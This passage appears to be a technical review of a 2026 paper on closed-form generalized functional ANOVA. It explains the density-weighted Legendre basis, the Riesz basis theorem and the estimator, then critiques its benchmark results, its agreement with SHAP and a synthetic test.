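A continuous feature has no finite list of categories, so Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Generalized Functional ANOVA in Closed-Form*, first posted in May 2026, use polynomials instead. They rescale each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and take the Legendre polynomials, which begin

P₁(x) = x, P₂(x) = (3x² − 1)/2, P₃(x) = (5x³ − 3x)/2.

Each of these integrates to zero from −1 to 1. For a group S, the analyst chooses a degree m_i of at least 1 for every feature in S. Apart from a constant factor, the basis function is

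ξ(x_S) = Π P_{m_i}(x_i) / p_S(x_S), multiplied over all features i in S,

where p_S is now the joint density of the features in S.

The division is what produces hierarchical orthogonality. Let T be a strict subset of S and g any function of the features in T. Everything in the average of ξ·g depends only on features in S, so p_S is the only density needed, and it cancels:

E[ξ(X_S)·g(X_T)] = ∫ (Π P_{m_i}(x_i) / p_S(x_S)) · g(x_T) · p_S(x_S) dx_S = ∫ Π P_{m_i}(x_i) · g(x_T) dx_S.

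At least one feature j is in S but not in T. It appears in the last integral only through P_{m_j}(x_j), whose integral is zero, so the whole average is zero. The argument does not require the features to be independent. Without the division, p_S would remain in the integral and the polynomial for x_j would no longer average to zero.

Orthogonality alone does not guarantee that these functions can represent every model, or that the weights are stable. The main theorem covers both by proving that the functions form a Riesz basis. This means that every function f with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and that its weights θ satisfy

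A · Σθ² ≤ E[f(X)²] ≤ B · Σθ²

for two fixed positive numbers A and B. If two models give nearly the same outputs, the left-hand inequality forces their weights to be close too. The terms of the expansion can also be added in any order, so collecting all the terms for S gives f_S. With independent, uniformly distributed features and the right scaling, A and B are both 1.

The theorem requires the joint density to stay between two positive bounds, as Bénard also does for TreeHFD's target. Basis functions can become large where the density is close to zero. In the yes-or-no example, if the two features agreed 99.8% of the time, each disagreeing combination would have a share of 0.001, and ψ₁₂ would equal −250 there. If a continuous density falls to zero, the basis functions can become arbitrarily large, so no B is large enough. Where the density is unbounded, weighted sums concentrated in that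 region can have large weights and almost no variance, so no A is small enough.

The theorem does not cover correlated Gaussian features, including those of the toy function. The hierarchical decomposition still exists and is unique for these features, by the result of Il Idrissi and colleagues, but nothing guarantees that it is stable.

### From the basis to an estimate

An infinite list of functions can't be computed, and the true densities are unknown. The estimator therefore limits both the order and the degree, and works as follows.

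1. Query the model once at each row of the dataset.
2. Standardise each feature and squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent.
3. For each group of at most K features, estimate the density as a short sum of Legendre polynomials. Each coefficient in the sum is just an average over the rows. Raise any estimate below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to that threshold.
4. Calculate the basis functions up to degree M at every row.
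5. Select useful functions with a standard procedure that trades accuracy against the number of terms, then fit their weights by least squares.
6. Centre the results and add up the terms for each group.

The midr package and TreeHFD impose orthogonality as an extra condition during the fit, whereas here it is already part of the functions.

The number of candidate weights is

Σ (number of groups of size k) · M^k, summed over k = 0, …, K.

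With M = 10, the highest degree in the tests, this gives the following totals.

| Features | Main effects only | Up to pairs | Up to triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 81 | 2,881 | 58,881 |
| 14 | 141 | 9,241 | 373,241 |
| 81 | 811 | 324,811 | about 85.6 million |

For 81 features, even pairs produce many more candidates than most datasets have rows.

### Six datasets and four kinds of model

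The team applied the estimator to boosted trees (XGBoost), neural networks, explainable boosting machines and neural additive models, treating each as a black box. The table gives the reconstruction R², with the highest order in brackets. The times are for XGBoost on a laptop and exclude model training.

| Dataset | Features | XGBoost | Neural network | Explainable boosting machine | Neural additive model | Time (s) |
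| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle rentals | 8 | 0.92 (2) | 0.91 (2) | 0.96 (2) | – | 9.8 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.86 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.89 (2) | 0.94 (1) | 11.0 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.91 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 0.90 (1) | – | 0.6 |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 0.89 (2) | 0.95 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 1.4 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.85 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 0.97 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 0.2 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 0.86 (1) | 0.89 (1) | 0.88 (1) | – | 3.5 |

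Every R² is at least 0.85. The superconductivity result is probably the most impressive, since main effects alone reproduce 89% of the variance of a neural network with 81 features. These are good results for a method that uses only the model's outputs at the existing rows, and they cover a much wider range of models than Ko's tests of STRIDE.

The missing variance is harder to interpret. The 0.86 for XGBoost on the housing data leaves out 14% of the variance, but this is probably not all higher-order interaction, because the estimator also loses variance on two models that have no interactions above pairs. On the same data, it misses 6% for the neural additive model, which is a sum of main effects, and 11% for the boosting machine. A perfect estimator would reproduce both models fully, so these losses must come from the limited degree of the polynomials, the density estimates or the selection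 of functions. Smooth polynomials cannot follow the jumps of a tree ensemble very closely. TreeHFD, which takes its grid from the trees, reproduced at least 97% of the variance in Bénard's tests, though with differently trained models.

An R² of 0.86 also leaves a typical residual of 0.37 standard deviations, which is large for explaining one prediction. The team argues against reproducing the last few percent, because Shapley values do so and their plots look noisy as a result. This argument is fair for a curve that describes the whole population, but weaker for explaining the prediction for a single house.

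The R² values come from the same rows as the fit, which inflates the result for the smallest dataset. The settings for diabetes allow 741 candidate functions for 768 patients. The selection step removes many of them, but the neural network's R² of 0.99 would be more convincing if it came from patients not used in the fit.

Hierarchical orthogonality holds only approximately. Among interactions with at least 1% of the output variance, the largest correlation with a main effect of the same features was just under 0.1, compared with at most 0.07 for TreeHFD. The team argues that a rough density estimate is enough because only its general trend matters for orthogonality. This somewhat understates how accurate the estimate must be. If it is wrong, p_S no longer cancels in the derivation, and the ratio of the true density to the estimate stays inside the integral. The error is small only if this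 ratio is nearly constant. The bicycle data also depart from the theory's assumptions, because features such as holiday and season take only a few values and have no density.

Stopping at a low order can also distort the remaining components, as it did when the interaction between x₁ and x₂ was attributed to x₃, a noisy copy of x₁·x₂. The R² of 0.89 doesn't show how many of the 81 main effects in the superconductivity model partly represent interactions among other features.

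### Agreement with SHAP

The team also ranked the features by the average size of their main effects and compared the rankings with those from SHAP on five datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.91 with TreeSHAP and 0.93 with both Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP, a faster approximation that uses a network's internals.

This agreement is little evidence that the components are correct, because main effects and Shapley values should agree only when interactions are weak. The lowest correlation, 0.76, comes from the bicycle data, where interactions are strong. The day of the week gets 1.5% of the total importance by its main effect and 9.9% by TreeSHAP. On these data the day matters mostly because it changes the hourly pattern, so its correct main effect should be small and differ from its TreeSHAP importance.

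### A test with known components

Checking the components themselves requires a function whose decomposition is known. The team constructed one with three features between −1 and 1 and the joint density

p(x) = ⅛ · (1 + ½·(x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₃)).

Each feature is uniformly distributed, and each pair has a correlation of 1/6. After simplification, the true main effects are

f₁ = 5x₁³ − 5x₁ and f₂ = 3x₂² + 2x₂ − 1.

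There is also an interaction between x₁ and x₂, and x₃ has no effect. With 10,000 samples, the estimated main effects followed the true curves closely, and the one for x₃ stayed near zero.

This check is useful but easy to pass. The team built the function from a few of its own basis functions, none above degree 8, and allowed the estimator degrees up to 10, so it could represent the function exactly. The correlations are weak. Because each feature is uniform, the density affects only the basis functions for pairs, but the published plots show only main effects, without error values. Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP, TreeHFD and both additive models also followed the true curves, so the test hardly separates good methods from bad ones. Bénard's simulation, which has stronger correlations, did separate them.

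A second version starts from Gaussian features with correlations of 0.5 and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. The density then falls to zero at the edges, which violates the theorem's condition. The estimated main effects again matched the true ones, which suggests that the method tolerates some violation of the condition, at least when the function is simple.

No theory yet shows under what conditions the estimates approach the true components as the data grow, or how fast. Ferrere and colleagues name this as the main limitation. Such a theory would have to combine the errors from the cut-offs, the density estimates and the fit, and the density may be much rougher than the function. They first described the algorithm as "simple but mighty", and in a later revision of the paper they present it as a proof of concept.

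Higher orders require more densities, and each is harder to estimate. A triple of features needs a three-dimensional density, and data quickly become sparse as dimensions are added. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (June 2026) describes density estimation as very difficult even for a moderate number of features, and uses TreeHFD to avoid it. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (October 2026) also uses TreeHFD. It appeared five months after the explicit basis for continuous features, but still describes the components as challenging to compute when features are dependent. Both applications can use tree ensembles, so they lose little by relying on TreeHFD. For a neural network with correlated inputs, the density-weighted basis avoids the need to train trees to imitate the network.
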